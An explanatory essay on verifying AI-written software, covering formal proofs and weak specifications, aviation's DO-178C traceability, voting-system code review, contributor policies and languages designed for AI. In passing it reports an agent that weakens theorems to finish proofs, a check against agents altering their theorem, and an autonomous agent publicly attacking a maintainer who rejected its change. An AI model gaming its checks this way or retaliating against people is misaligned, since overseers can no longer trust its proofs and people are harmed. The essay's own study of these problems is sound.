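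For a library that decompresses files, the theorem would be roughly that the test program, given any file smaller than 64 MB, finishes normally without accessing memory it shouldn't or failing any of its own checks. This includes files that an attacker has built to break it. Nobody could test every possible file, because the number of them has more than 150 million digits. Some test programs also compress data, decompress it and check that nothing has changed, and for those the theorem covers that check too.

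### What Claude wrote and fixed

The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A binary of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. The whole seL4 proof had passed one million lines by 2022, after more than a decade of work.

Claude also found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that parses XML. Others appear only when the input is tens of megabytes long, which a fuzzer is unlikely to generate. Finding these bugs is useful even if the theorems are narrow. But where Claude patched a library, the proof applies only to the patched version, and people who install the original still have the bug.

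In two cases the project proved more than the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression method, follows the published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of the language.

Lim and colleagues list token costs among the things the project still has to reduce. If a line of proof takes roughly ten tokens, 600,000 lines take six million, which would cost $150 at the February price of Claude Opus 4.6. Failed attempts could multiply that many times. Even a hundred times as much, $15,000, would be far less than the cost of the two person-years that researchers spent on seL4's binary proof, though that proof established much more than the absence of crashes.

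The 64 MB limit is a setting, and the project could raise it by regenerating the theorems and redoing the proofs. Other limits are harder to remove. The model of Linux covers only programs that do one thing at a time and contain all their code in one file. It doesn't cover web browsers and most servers, which run many tasks at once and load shared libraries when they start.

These theorems don't require trusting the compiler, because each proof is about the compiler's output. However, that output is a RISC-V test program with extra checks, while most people run ordinary builds on Intel-compatible or Arm processors. To apply the result to their own copy, they have to trust the compiler that built it, and Thompson's attack would still work there. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), published eight days after the announcement, presents a machine-checked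 proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the processor family in most PCs. This brings such proofs closer to the binaries people install.

### A correct proof about a library with a bug

Lim and colleagues wrote a 19-line library to show what a proof about a harness can miss. Programs use it to open a block of data, read the data in pieces and close it. Suppose the block is 64 bytes long and a program requests 40 bytes at a time. The first read works and leaves 24 bytes. The second should return only those 24, but the library checks the request against the total size of 64, so it copies 40 bytes, including 16 from beyond the end of the data.

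The harness opens the data, reads it once and closes it. Since the bug never affects a first read, Claude could correctly prove that this harness never crashes. Someone who saw the library labeled "verified" would reasonably assume that more had been proved.

Real harnesses are often just as narrow. Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the libraries with published proofs and counted how many of each library's functions its harness uses. They also had AI agents write broader harnesses, which turn the input into any permitted sequence of calls:

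| Library | Purpose | Functions used by the original harness | Functions used by the broader harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| cJSON | Data files | 6.5% | 100% |
| libpcap | Capturing network traffic | 9.4% | 88.7% |
| zstd | Compression | 30.3% | 90.4% |
| bzip2 | Compression | 33.3% | 100% |
| zlib | Compression | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| Average of all 29 | | 22.1% | 89.3% |

A harness that reaches 100% may still not call the functions in every order that a program might. The broader harnesses are meant to allow every order, but proofs about them are harder. Instead of following one short sequence of calls, the prover has to find facts that stay true after any number of calls, such as that the reading position never passes the end of the data. Lim and colleagues haven't supplied such proofs. They published the harnesses as challenges for others, and found new bugs just by using them for ordinary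 testing.

A reviewer who relies on a proof reads the harness instead of the library. Reading zlib's 17,445 lines would take about 44 hours at the pace recommended in the Cisco study, whereas reading a harness that makes three calls takes a minute. But a specification that covers more also takes longer to read. The broader harness for the 19-line example is about 50 lines long, comments included. A proof would be especially valuable for OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, which encrypt internet traffic, but Lim and colleagues left them out because each offers more than 2,000 functions and nobody could properly review a harness that size.

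### True, proved and useless

A specification can also be too weak because it leaves out part of what people want. Suppose it requires only that a sorting function return a list b in order, meaning that bᵢ ≤ bⱼ whenever i < j. An empty list meets this requirement because it has no two numbers in the wrong order. An AI could therefore write a function that ignores its input and always returns an empty list, then correctly prove that the function meets the specification.

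The specification should also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. For the input 3, 1, 3, the two versions accept different results:

| Output | Must be in order | Must be in order and contain the same numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 3 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Empty list | Accepted | Rejected |
| 1, 3 | Accepted | Rejected |
| 3, 1, 3 | Rejected | Rejected |

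A theorem can also be empty because its assumptions are impossible to satisfy. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench. Researchers gave a model the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). When the model translated this into formal logic, it declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem is provable with 51 or any other number at the end. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem instead of finding the bug.

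The no-crash theorems are meaningful, but they leave out most of what users care about. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, so someone has to write the rules down before a proof can cover them.

### How well programmers judge AI-written assertions

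If an AI writes the specification, people have to judge whether it is right. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, July 2026) reports an experiment on how well programmers do this. The 86 participants all knew Python, and about two thirds were professional developers. Each participant saw ten short functions. Every function came with an English description and an assertion, a line of code that checks whether the function's result is acceptable. Participants had to assume the function was correct and decide whether the assertion described it accurately.

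Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Years of experience, skill in Python and practice in writing assertions made no measurable difference.

One function returns the numbers that two lists have in common, without duplicates. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it returns [1]. The incorrect assertion kept duplicates from the first list, so it required [1, 1] instead. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion accepted it.

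Most of the tasks also included a comment explaining the assertion in English. Even accurate comments didn't significantly improve people's judgement. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions led to more mistakes than accurate comments did, and made people more confident than they were without a comment. An AI that explains its specifications could therefore make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate.

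These results imply that human approval is a weak filter for errors. If 10% of a model's assertions were wrong, reviewers like these would approve 51% of the wrong ones and reject 26% of the right ones. About 7% of the approved assertions would still be wrong.

The experiment is only indirectly about proofs. Its incorrect assertions rejected some correct results, so an attempt to prove that correct code satisfies them would fail and alert somebody. The danger is that an AI would then change the code to fit the bad assertion. Assertions that are too weak cause more trouble because their proofs succeed. In an example from Kaufman and Murali, a model had to check a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are close together. The model's assertion checked nothing when the answer was no, so a function that always answered no would pass.

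Participants also rated how fully each assertion described its function. For correct assertions, these ratings rose with the number of bugs the assertion could catch, but the correlation was only 0.18. Kaufman and Murali conclude that developers have an intuitive sense of completeness, but the correlation is too weak for reviewers to rely on that sense when approving a specification.

The assertions came from two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the study tested how well people notice mistakes, and there is no reason to think that has improved. The functions were also short and self-contained, and specifications for whole programs are probably harder to judge.

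### Models write proofs better than specifications

Models are good at writing proofs when somebody else supplies the specification. *HarnessLLM* (2026) cites a 90% success rate for AutoVerus, which writes and repairs proofs about Rust programs. The October project shows how far this ability now extends.

Models score much lower when they have to write the specification themselves and researchers check whether it is faithful. Tolmach and Klaus of Runtime Verification collect several results from 2026. SysMoBench asks models to describe existing software in TLA+, a formal language for modelling systems. The leading models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code. In one test, Claude had to describe the method the database Etcd uses to keep several computers in agreement. Its answer passed every check, but it was essentially a specification from the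 appendix of the paper that introduced the method and had little to do with Etcd.

In another study, an agent stated graduate-level mathematics in the language of the proof checker Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of its statements as well formed, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. In a study of specifications for Rust programs, models wrote specifications that left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones. Other models that judged the specifications missed a quarter of these faults, so review by a second AI helps but isn't enough.

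Results improve when the agents can compare their work with a running program. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate functions from CPython, the program that runs nearly all Python code, into Lean. Each translation had to match real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before any agent tried to prove anything about it. A different agent then had to approve the work. By 9 November the agents had accepted 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython, and filed 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

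Translating the code captures the program's actual behavior well, but it can't show what the program should do, because a faithful translation of a faulty function contains the same fault.

### Should proof replace reading?

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that AI will bring formal verification into the mainstream, and would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. A model's tendency to make things up does little harm in writing proofs, because the proof checker rejects any invalid step and the model tries again. Kleppmann accepts that defining the specification will become the difficult part, but expects this to take much less work than writing proofs by hand did.

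In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues also argue for proofs, because a finite set of tests can't separate correct code from code that only looks plausible. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* presents proof as an alternative to racing to patch each new vulnerability, though Galois has a business interest in verification.

A researcher at zkSecurity already has AI agents write programs directly in RISC-V assembly language, without any C or Rust, and prove them correct in Lean. The programs run inside a cryptographic system that reveals little about their execution. If one fails, people may never find out why, so it is worth proving in advance that the programs contain no bugs. This is close to what Musk predicted, except that a person can still read the theorem.

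The doubters mostly accept that the proofs are valid. Tolmach and Klaus object that a proof about a model's interpretation of some code isn't a proof about the code. The October project avoided that problem by working on binaries, but its theorems are narrow, as Lim and colleagues complain. A verified program can also fail outside the verified part, as IronFleet and similar systems did. Ten AI agents wrote a compression library, lean-zip, and proved it correct, but *Who watches the watchers* reports bugs in a part that the proofs didn't cover.

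People make these mistakes too. Symbolic Software (2026) alleges that a formal specification by the company Cryspen computed a different function from ML-KEM, the encryption standard it was supposed to describe. According to this account, the error had been there since August 2024, and no proof exposed it because the tools were set to assume that the code matched. This is one side of a dispute between the two firms. If the account is accurate, specialists missed the error even though they could compare the specification with an official standard, which most software lacks.

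### Checking the specification

One remedy is to keep the specification small and reuse it. For example, the project could generate the no-crash theorem for any harness. Theorem's *lf-lean* applies the same idea to translating programs from Rocq to Lean. The specification says that the translation must mean the same as the original, and a tool derives it from the original code. Once people have checked the tool, they can use it on any number of programs, but only where a trusted original exists.

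The property that matters can sometimes be stated in one sentence. For example, Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that any transaction a payment system accepts can pay its fees when it runs. Customers can decide whether they want this property without reading any code, but someone still has to check that the formal version matches the sentence.

People can also ask for a proof about the specification itself. *libshrincs* (2026) presents a C library with a proof that the code follows its specification, and also formalises an argument that the specification has the intended security. Reviewers can then concentrate on whether security is defined correctly, a more familiar question for cryptographers than whether each line of a specification is right.

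Writing the specification independently of the code helps, as it did with seL4, because mistakes in one conflict with the other. *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (2026) pairs an agent that writes harnesses with separate checks on whether they are sound and precise. In tests on the networking tools curl and libuv, existing verifiers running the harnesses exposed known past errors. To guard against deliberate cheating, Axiom uses a tool that checks whether the agent has altered the theorem it was supposed to prove.

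Testing the specification is probably the remedy that takes the least effort. OpenNET reports that the verified Python interpreter agreed with real Python on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The roughly 850 disagreements were all known special cases. Without such a test, the proof would show only that the interpreter follows its formal description, which might not match Python's actual behavior.

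When there is nothing to compare a specification with, testers can check whether it rejects deliberately wrong programs. The sorting table is a small test of this kind, in which the empty list exposes the weak version. This suits the people in Kaufman and Murali's experiment better than asking whether a formula looks right, because they would only have to judge whether a particular result is acceptable. A librarian who can't read Lean can still say that a book returned 30 days late should incur a five-dollar fine. A rule that accepted proofs in place of readable code could therefore require developers to publish a list of such cases with every specification, including wrong results that the specification rejects, and to have the people who asked for the software approve them.

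## Aircraft software: a rule that already demands readable layers

For decades, aviation regulators have expected written requirements, source code and documented links between them. They rely on DO-178C, a standard from the US body RTCA, which published the first version in the early 1980s and the current one in 2011. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts DO-178C as one way, though not the only way, to get aircraft software approved. A manufacturer that chooses DO-178C must follow it in full.

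### More checks for worse failures

Regulators want any failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test software for that long, since a billion hours on one computer is about 114,000 years. DO-178C therefore sets objectives for how people write and check the software, and requires evidence that they met each one. *DesCert* (2022), a project on designing software for certification, lists the standard's five software levels, which depend on the worst effect a failure could have. Some objectives also require independence, meaning someone other than the author does the check.

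| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Requiring independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Manufacturers seldom publish what compliance costs, so these counts are only a rough guide to the effort. The largest step is from Level D to Level C, which adds 36 objectives. Going from Level C to Level A adds nine, but also requires an independent check for 25 more objectives.

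The readable layers also become compulsory at the step from Level D to Level C. At Level D, the objectives for low-level requirements, which describe the detailed design, don't apply, according to *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022). The FAA also doesn't count source code as part of the approved design at that level. A law requiring readable code for all software would therefore be stricter than the rules for some airliner software.

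### One requirement, from sentence to machine code

Suppose an airliner has to warn its pilots when it comes close to the ground with its wheels up. A simplified version of the chain would be:

| Layer | Content |
|---|---|
| High-level requirement 12 | The software shall turn on the warning whenever the aircraft is below 800 feet and its wheels are not down |
| Low-level requirement 47 | Set `warn` to 1 if `height` is less than 800 and `gear_down` is 0. Otherwise set it to 0 |
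| Source code | `warn = (height < 800 && !gear_down);` |
| Object code (the standard's name for machine code) | Compare the height with 800, skip ahead if it isn't lower, check the wheels, store the result |

Reviewers can follow the links down to check whether the programmers left anything out, and up to check whether they added anything. If somebody added a line that switched off the warning for one flight number, the program would pass every test that didn't use that number. But the line would have no requirement above it, so a reviewer would have to ask what it was for.

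Testing provides a second chance to catch it. Testers write their tests from the requirements, then measure which parts of the code the tests ran. At Level C the tests must run every statement, and at Level B every decision must also go both ways. At Level A testers must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. For the wheels warning, three tests are enough:

| Test | Below 800 feet? | Wheels down? | Warning |
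|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | On |
| 2 | No | No | Off |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Off |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in height, and tests 1 and 3 only in the wheels. A decision with ten independent conditions needs at least 11 such tests, whereas trying every combination would take 1,024.

This works better against hidden triggers than random testing does, because testers don't have to guess the flight number; they only have to notice a branch that always went the same way during testing. It works less well if the exception is in a table of data, since the code that reads the table runs on every flight.

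*Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) describes a project that built such a chain, using a tool to link three levels of requirements to functions in the source code. A code generator produced much of that code from a model, and engineers then adjusted it by hand. Aviation therefore has experience with code that no person wrote, although such generators start from a precise model instead of a request in English.

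*ReqToCode* (2026) points out that AI-written code usually isn't linked to any requirement unless a developer adds the link. It proposes making requirements part of the program, so that code won't compile unless it refers to a valid one. That would prevent missing links, but an AI could still cite a valid requirement next to code that does something else, so somebody has to compare the two.

### Machine code that no source line explains

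Testers may measure coverage on the source code, but if a Level A program contains machine code that developers can't trace directly to source statements, they must do additional verification on that machine code. LDRA, which sells testing tools, quotes this requirement from the standard in its *Object Code Verification Technical Briefing*. The requirement dates from 1992, according to Morton's *Object Code Verification and DO-178C Objective A7-9*. Morton's example is a check that some compilers insert to stop a program from reading past the end of a list. The check adds a branch that isn't in the source, so tests could cover every source line and never take that branch.

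AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* describes an accepted approach of identifying and verifying the untraceable code that a compiler generates. AdaCore, which sells Ada compilers, did this for one version of its own compiler. Developers can also do this by hand with a small sample program.

A sample program is a sensible way to study a compiler that nobody has tampered with, but it wouldn't expose one like Thompson's, which altered only two particular programs. To guard against such a compiler, developers would have to examine the binary installed on the aircraft.

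Optimisation makes tracing harder. *Object-to-Source Mapping under Optimization* (2026) explains that a compiler can merge several conditions into one branch, or replace the branch with an instruction that selects a value. A complete recording of the processor's steps might then not show whether the height or the wheels decided the outcome. Engineers can test a less optimised build, but it is a different binary from the one that flies. They can also restrict what the compiler does, which may make the program slower, or add instructions that record each condition, which can disturb the program being measured.

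If an AI wrote the binary directly, as Musk predicts, the extra duty at Level A would in effect cover the whole program.

### Letting a tool replace a check

Manufacturers who rely on a tool's output without fully checking it must qualify the tool, which means showing that it is reliable enough for the job. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) distinguishes development tools, such as compilers and code generators, which can introduce errors, from tools that only verify the software.

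Tool qualification has five levels, and the first is the strictest. The FAA's conversion table for older tools puts a development tool for Level A software at the first level. It puts verification tools at the fourth or fifth, because a tool that only checks software can miss an error but can't add one.

Compilers usually aren't qualified, because the tests run on the code they produce. But Ansys sells a code generator for SCADE, a graphical design language, with qualification evidence for the strictest level. Customers can review the design and skip much of the review of the generated C code. So aviation already lets people skip much of the review of a layer, as long as the layer above it is exact and somebody has checked the translator about as carefully as Level A software. A supplement to DO-178C also lets formal proofs replace some reviews and tests.

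A language model could hardly qualify as a code generator in this way. The strictest levels require developers to trace the tool's own code to its requirements, and *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems* describes matching a model's parameters to particular functions as practically impossible. That paper is about models that run on the aircraft, but the same obstacle applies to a model that writes code. A manufacturer can still use the model to write code and then verify that code as if a person had written it.

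An AI reviewer would face less strict requirements as a verification tool. But for the 30 objectives that require independence at Level A, using the same model to write and check the code would defeat the purpose of that independence.

### What regulators said in 2025 and 2026

Regulators' recent work on AI mostly concerns systems that assist pilots and controllers, not code that AI writes. These systems fit DO-178C poorly. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a model's training process and weights take the place of its source code, and the requirements specify neither. ED-324, an industry standard for such systems, had a target date of December 2026.

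The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and took comments until March. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that, as of September 2026, EASA had not yet published its responses and a second proposal for particular areas of aviation was still to come.

The agency came closer to the subject of AI-written code in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that month. EASA (2026) wrote that AI tools may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify their output. An organisation that relies on the output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Applied to programming, this restates the existing rule. More specific guidance may follow, since Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "trustworthy AI tools"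 among the agency's work until 2027.

JDA Solutions' *BWB and AI* says that no FAA rule or circular covers AI-based aircraft design. The consultancy expects the FAA to hold AI output to the same requirements as any other final design data. It was writing about airframes, but if the FAA took the same approach to software, DO-178C would apply whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

### Voting systems

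Election authorities also demand source code, and they go further than aviation in linking it to the binary. The US Election Assistance Commission adopted version 2.0 of its Voluntary Voting System Guidelines in 2021. The guidelines are optional nationally, but many states require some form of federal testing or certification. A manufacturer gives its source code to an accredited laboratory for review. The laboratory then carries out a witnessed build, in which it compiles the reviewed code in a clean environment and records hashes of the resulting files. Officials can later check the software on their machines against those hashes.

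Outsiders normally can't see the code or repeat the build, so voters have to trust the laboratory. Under Debian's rule, by contrast, anyone can rebuild a package and compare the result.

Source code review has also missed serious problems. In 2007, California gave University of California researchers the source code of voting systems from three manufacturers. The researchers found serious security flaws in all three, even though the systems had already passed the testing of the time, which included rules on coding style.

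Switzerland's rules on electronic voting require the operator to publish the source code and documentation, with exceptions for widely used components such as operating systems, and to make the build verifiable. Publication under an earlier version of the rules exposed a flaw in 2019, when Swiss Post released the code of a new system. The system shuffled encrypted votes so that nobody could link them to voters, and produced a mathematical proof that the shuffle had changed none of them. Within weeks, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague found that whoever ran the shuffle could change votes and still produce a proof that passed. Swiss Post said that the error had come to light in 2017 and that its supplier, Scytl, had not fully corrected it.

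This is unusually direct evidence that a readable layer helps. The flaw survived while only insiders were responsible for fixing it, and outsiders exposed it before the system went into use. But those outsiders were experts in cryptography, who are more likely to examine election software than the software in a parking meter.

### LLVM's policy and Article 14

Open-source projects have no inspectors, so some make contributors responsible for what they submit. LLVM, a collection of compiler components that many programming languages depend on, requires contributors to read and review AI-written code before asking anyone else to. Under its policy, contributors "should be able to answer questions about their work during review". Manita and Amari (2026), in *Regulating the Machine Contributor*, take this to mean answering without going back to the AI, although the wording they quote doesn't require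 this. Contributors must also label AI-assisted work, and LLVM bans agents that act without a person involved.

The duty takes little effort to impose because a maintainer can reject a change that its contributor can't explain. Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, has shown that such rules can be enforced. In February 2026 an autonomous agent submitted a change to the library, and a maintainer closed it two days later under the project's ban on agents. The agent then published a blog post attacking the maintainer by name.

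The same agent also sent a submission to SymPy, a mathematics library whose policy covered only people using AI. Contributors caught it anyway. Manita proposed an amendment to close the gap, but SymPy had not adopted it by 7 May.

None of the six policies that Manita and Amari compared limits how much anyone can submit, so maintainers can still run out of time. Their study also has no figures on whether LLVM's rule has reduced defects.

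Manita and Amari call LLVM's rule stricter than Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those for screening job applicants, so that people can oversee them in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The article doesn't require readable code. Elsewhere, the Act lets authorities demand a high-risk system's source code if documents and tests prove insufficient, but it doesn't ensure that they can understand the code.

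The comparison with LLVM is a little unfair, because LLVM's rule covers code before a project accepts it, while Article 14 covers the use of a finished AI system. If an AI wrote the library's calculator for fines, Article 14 wouldn't apply to the result, since the calculator itself contains no AI.

The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its original timetable applied Article 14 to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Even on the original timetable, Article 14 would have applied for only four months by now, which is too short to judge its effect. For aircraft, EASA is writing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into its own proposed rules.

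### Whether the aviation rules prevent crashes

DO-178C shows that authorities can enforce a duty to keep readable layers. A small number of identifiable companies build aircraft, and the aircraft can't carry passengers until a regulator approves them. Regulators can also ask for any of the evidence behind an approval. None of this is true of a company that updates its website fifty times a day or someone who publishes a free program under a false name.

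Evidence that the duty prevents failures is weaker. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) repeats a claim that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft has resulted from a failure of software certified under DO-178. Even if that is right, backup systems, trained pilots and strict maintenance help prevent crashes, and accident investigators have improved all three over the same decades. Nobody flies a comparable fleet without the standard, so the effect of traceability can't be separated from the effects of these other safeguards.

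Faults still get through. In 2015 the FAA ordered airlines to switch the Boeing 787's electrical power off and on at regular intervals. A counter in the generator control software overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, which could have shut down all the generators at once. The period matches the limit of a signed 32-bit count of hundredths of a second, the same kind of limit as in the fine calculator. *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue* (Ryan, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the FAA cleared a navigation software problem on the 737 MAX 10 on the grounds that pilots stay in control when it occurs.

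The claim about crashes also depends on what counts as a software failure. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after a function called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. The software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were dangerous. Traceability could have confirmed that every line of code matched one of those requirements.

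Boeing's safety analysis rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. Any rule that ties the amount of checking to the severity of failure depends on such a rating, and the company that proposes the rating saves money if it is low.

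## Languages built for AI models, and what readability costs

Aircraft manufacturers pay for readable layers because regulators require them. A rule for other software would need benefits that justify its drawbacks, which people who want to drop readable code expect to be large. Code written for human readers might run more slowly than code written only for the processor, use more tokens, which AI companies charge for, and limit the abilities of the models that write it. Researchers have partly measured each of these effects, and most of the effects they measured are small. The main exception is an experiment on school mathematics, in which a model trained to give answers that people could check was about 20 percentage points less accurate than one trained only to be right.

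### Terse languages and strict ones

Some programmers have begun designing languages for AI to write. Those who mainly want to save tokens give up human readability on purpose. The documentation of ilo, a language that "AI agents write, not humans", compares four lines of Python that add tax to a price with one line of ilo. After listing its inputs, the ilo line does the whole calculation like this:

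```
s=*p q;t=*s r;+s t
```

Operators come first, so `*p q` means p times q. The documentation gives a count of 10 tokens for the full line and 30 for the Python. It also gives 20 characters for the full line, which actually has 36, so the token count may be wrong too. A programmer could learn the notation in an afternoon. But the Python names `price`, `quantity` and `rate` are missing, as they are from a binary, so even a reader who knows the notation can't tell that `r` is a tax rate.

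Clank also shortens names to save tokens, but it adds strict checks. Its compiler tracks each function's side effects, and programmers can attach contracts, which are conditions that a function's inputs or results must meet.

Other designers add checks like these and keep the code readable. In January 2026 Jordan Hubbard, a co-founder of the FreeBSD operating system, released NanoLang. Willison (2026) describes it in *jordanhubbard/nanolang* as a language that makes tests mandatory, avoids ambiguous syntax and aims to suit both human readers and AI. Its compiler translates programs into C, so reviewers can read either version.

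AILANG (2026), a language by Mark Edmondson, requires functions to declare their effects, meaning anything they do besides calculating a result, such as reading a file or contacting the network. According to Neward's catalogue of languages for AI, whoever starts an AILANG program must also grant permission for each effect. If the library's fine calculator declared no effects, the compiler would reject a version that also deleted the library's catalogue, so a reviewer could rule out that deletion by reading one line. Permissions can still be misused, because a function allowed to contact the network to renew a loan could also send the borrower's records somewhere else.

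Edmondson argues in *Programming Languages for AI, not Humans* that it is far less trouble to settle a doubtful point at compile time than to discover it in a crash. That makes the compiler very important, and AI agents write AILANG's compiler. Reviewers have some protection because AILANG compiles to ordinary Go, a widely used language, and they can read the result.

Other proposals would do more to help human readers. AkitaOnRails' *AI Agents* (2026) proposes a language in which every line records the requirement it serves and the test that covers it, which would build the kind of traceability used in aviation into the grammar. Aver's developers want AI to generate code that people can inspect and constrain. They compared its legibility with Python's, but AI models did the reviewing, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well people can read it.

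There is little evidence yet that any of these languages makes models more accurate. In 2025 AILANG's developers reported that 67% of the AILANG programs written by three leading models compiled, compared with about 45% for "Python-style code". The 45% figure is hard to believe for ordinary Python. In a separate test that year, when Claude 3.7, already an older model, filled gaps in Python programs, 84.5% of them passed all their tests.

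### How many tokens readers cost

In *The Hidden Cost of Readability*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how many tokens models use for spaces, indentation and line breaks in code. This formatting helps people see a program's structure, but most compilers ignore it. Removing it from one small Java program cut the count from 60 tokens to 47. Across 100,000 files in each language, the saving was 14.7% for Java, 13.2% for both C# and C++, and only 4.0% for Python, where indentation and line breaks are part of the grammar.

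Pan and colleagues then asked ten models to complete programs with a piece missing, once with formatting and once without. Removing the formatting saved about a quarter of the input tokens and caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. The models still formatted their own code, so output shrank by only 2.5%. When the researchers asked for unformatted code, GPT-4o cut its output by an average of 27.2% but made more mistakes in Python. Gemini 1.5 also removed necessary spaces, as in `staticbool`, and its success rate in C++ fell from 67.2% to 11.1%.

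These savings need not make code harder for people to read. Pan and colleagues wrote a converter that strips the formatting before code goes to a model and restores it afterwards, in an average of 76 milliseconds. *Token Sugar* (2025) extends the idea to common code patterns, which the model writes in a shorthand that a tool can expand. Both methods work because the tool can determine exactly what is missing, but a tool could turn ilo's `r` back into `rate` only if someone had kept a list of the names.

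Formatting code for readability costs little. If a line of C++ takes ten tokens, writing 100,000 lines once would cost $25 at the February price of Claude Opus 4.6, including about $3 for formatting.

The finished program is also a small share of the tokens an AI agent writes. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, gave five models 100 programming-contest problems in each of four languages. For the three models with downloadable weights, the finished program was typically 4.5% to 8.4% of the output tokens, depending on the language. The rest was reasoning, tests and discarded versions. Python's share was 5.8%, so shrinking the program by two thirds, the reduction claimed for ilo, would save about 4% of the output.

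Switching to a less familiar language increases token use much more than that. Models have seen far less OCaml than Python, and on the same problems they used between 28% and 69% more tokens in OCaml, depending on the model. The extra tokens went on fixing errors; finished OCaml programs were about as long as those in Java or Rust. In 92% of the cases where Google's Gemma 4 failed in OCaml, the program didn't compile. On one problem, the model had the right method from the start but kept resubmitting identical broken code before it identified the mistake.

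Models will probably do even worse in a new language they have not seen in training, so a terse one could easily add more tokens than it saves. Training on the language could help, but nobody has shown how much. In *A Language For Agents*, the programmer Armin Ronacher accepts that agents do much better in languages they learned in training, but he expects more new languages because other features matter too.

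Contest problems are short, which limits how far these results apply. In a large project, an agent rereads existing code many times, so terse code would save more input tokens, though these are cheaper than output tokens. Teaching Gemma to stop once its code works would save more than a new grammar, and may be easier. It typically needed 1,820 tokens to reach its first correct Python program, then generated another 3,628 before it finished, many of them polishing code that already worked.

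### Programs in languages nobody reads

Few people can read Brainfuck, the language of eight symbols, which makes it a rough stand-in for machine code. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote generators for it, as GPT-5.4 did. To find out whether the generators helped, the researchers also made both models solve the same 80 short problems by writing Brainfuck directly:

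| How the agent wrote Brainfuck | Solved by Claude Opus 4.6 | Solved by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 27 of 80 | 29 of 80 |
| Through a generator in Python | 64 | 79 |
| Through a generator in JavaScript | 63 | 77 |
| Through a generator in Rust | 55 | 79 |

On one problem, Claude's handwritten 1,884-byte program failed, while the 24,500-byte program from Claude's generator passed every test. Using fewer symbols was counterproductive because Claude could not keep track of what each memory cell held without naming it.

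Weaker models improved when the researchers gave them readable code to build on. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved only 12 problems when given written advice to use a generator, but it solved 64 when given a small library of helper functions taken mostly from Claude Opus 4.6's work. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in the test, hardly benefited and solved seven.

Unreadable notation alone doesn't stop models from writing working programs. Three of the six agents solved all 80 problems in Whitespace, a language whose programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks and so look blank to a person. Those solutions were often short enough to write directly. The readable layer helped where programs were long and one misplaced symbol could ruin them, as in most machine code. Newer models can presumably write longer programs without that layer, but these results give no reason to think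 that doing so would save effort.

### From seven hours to 0.41 seconds

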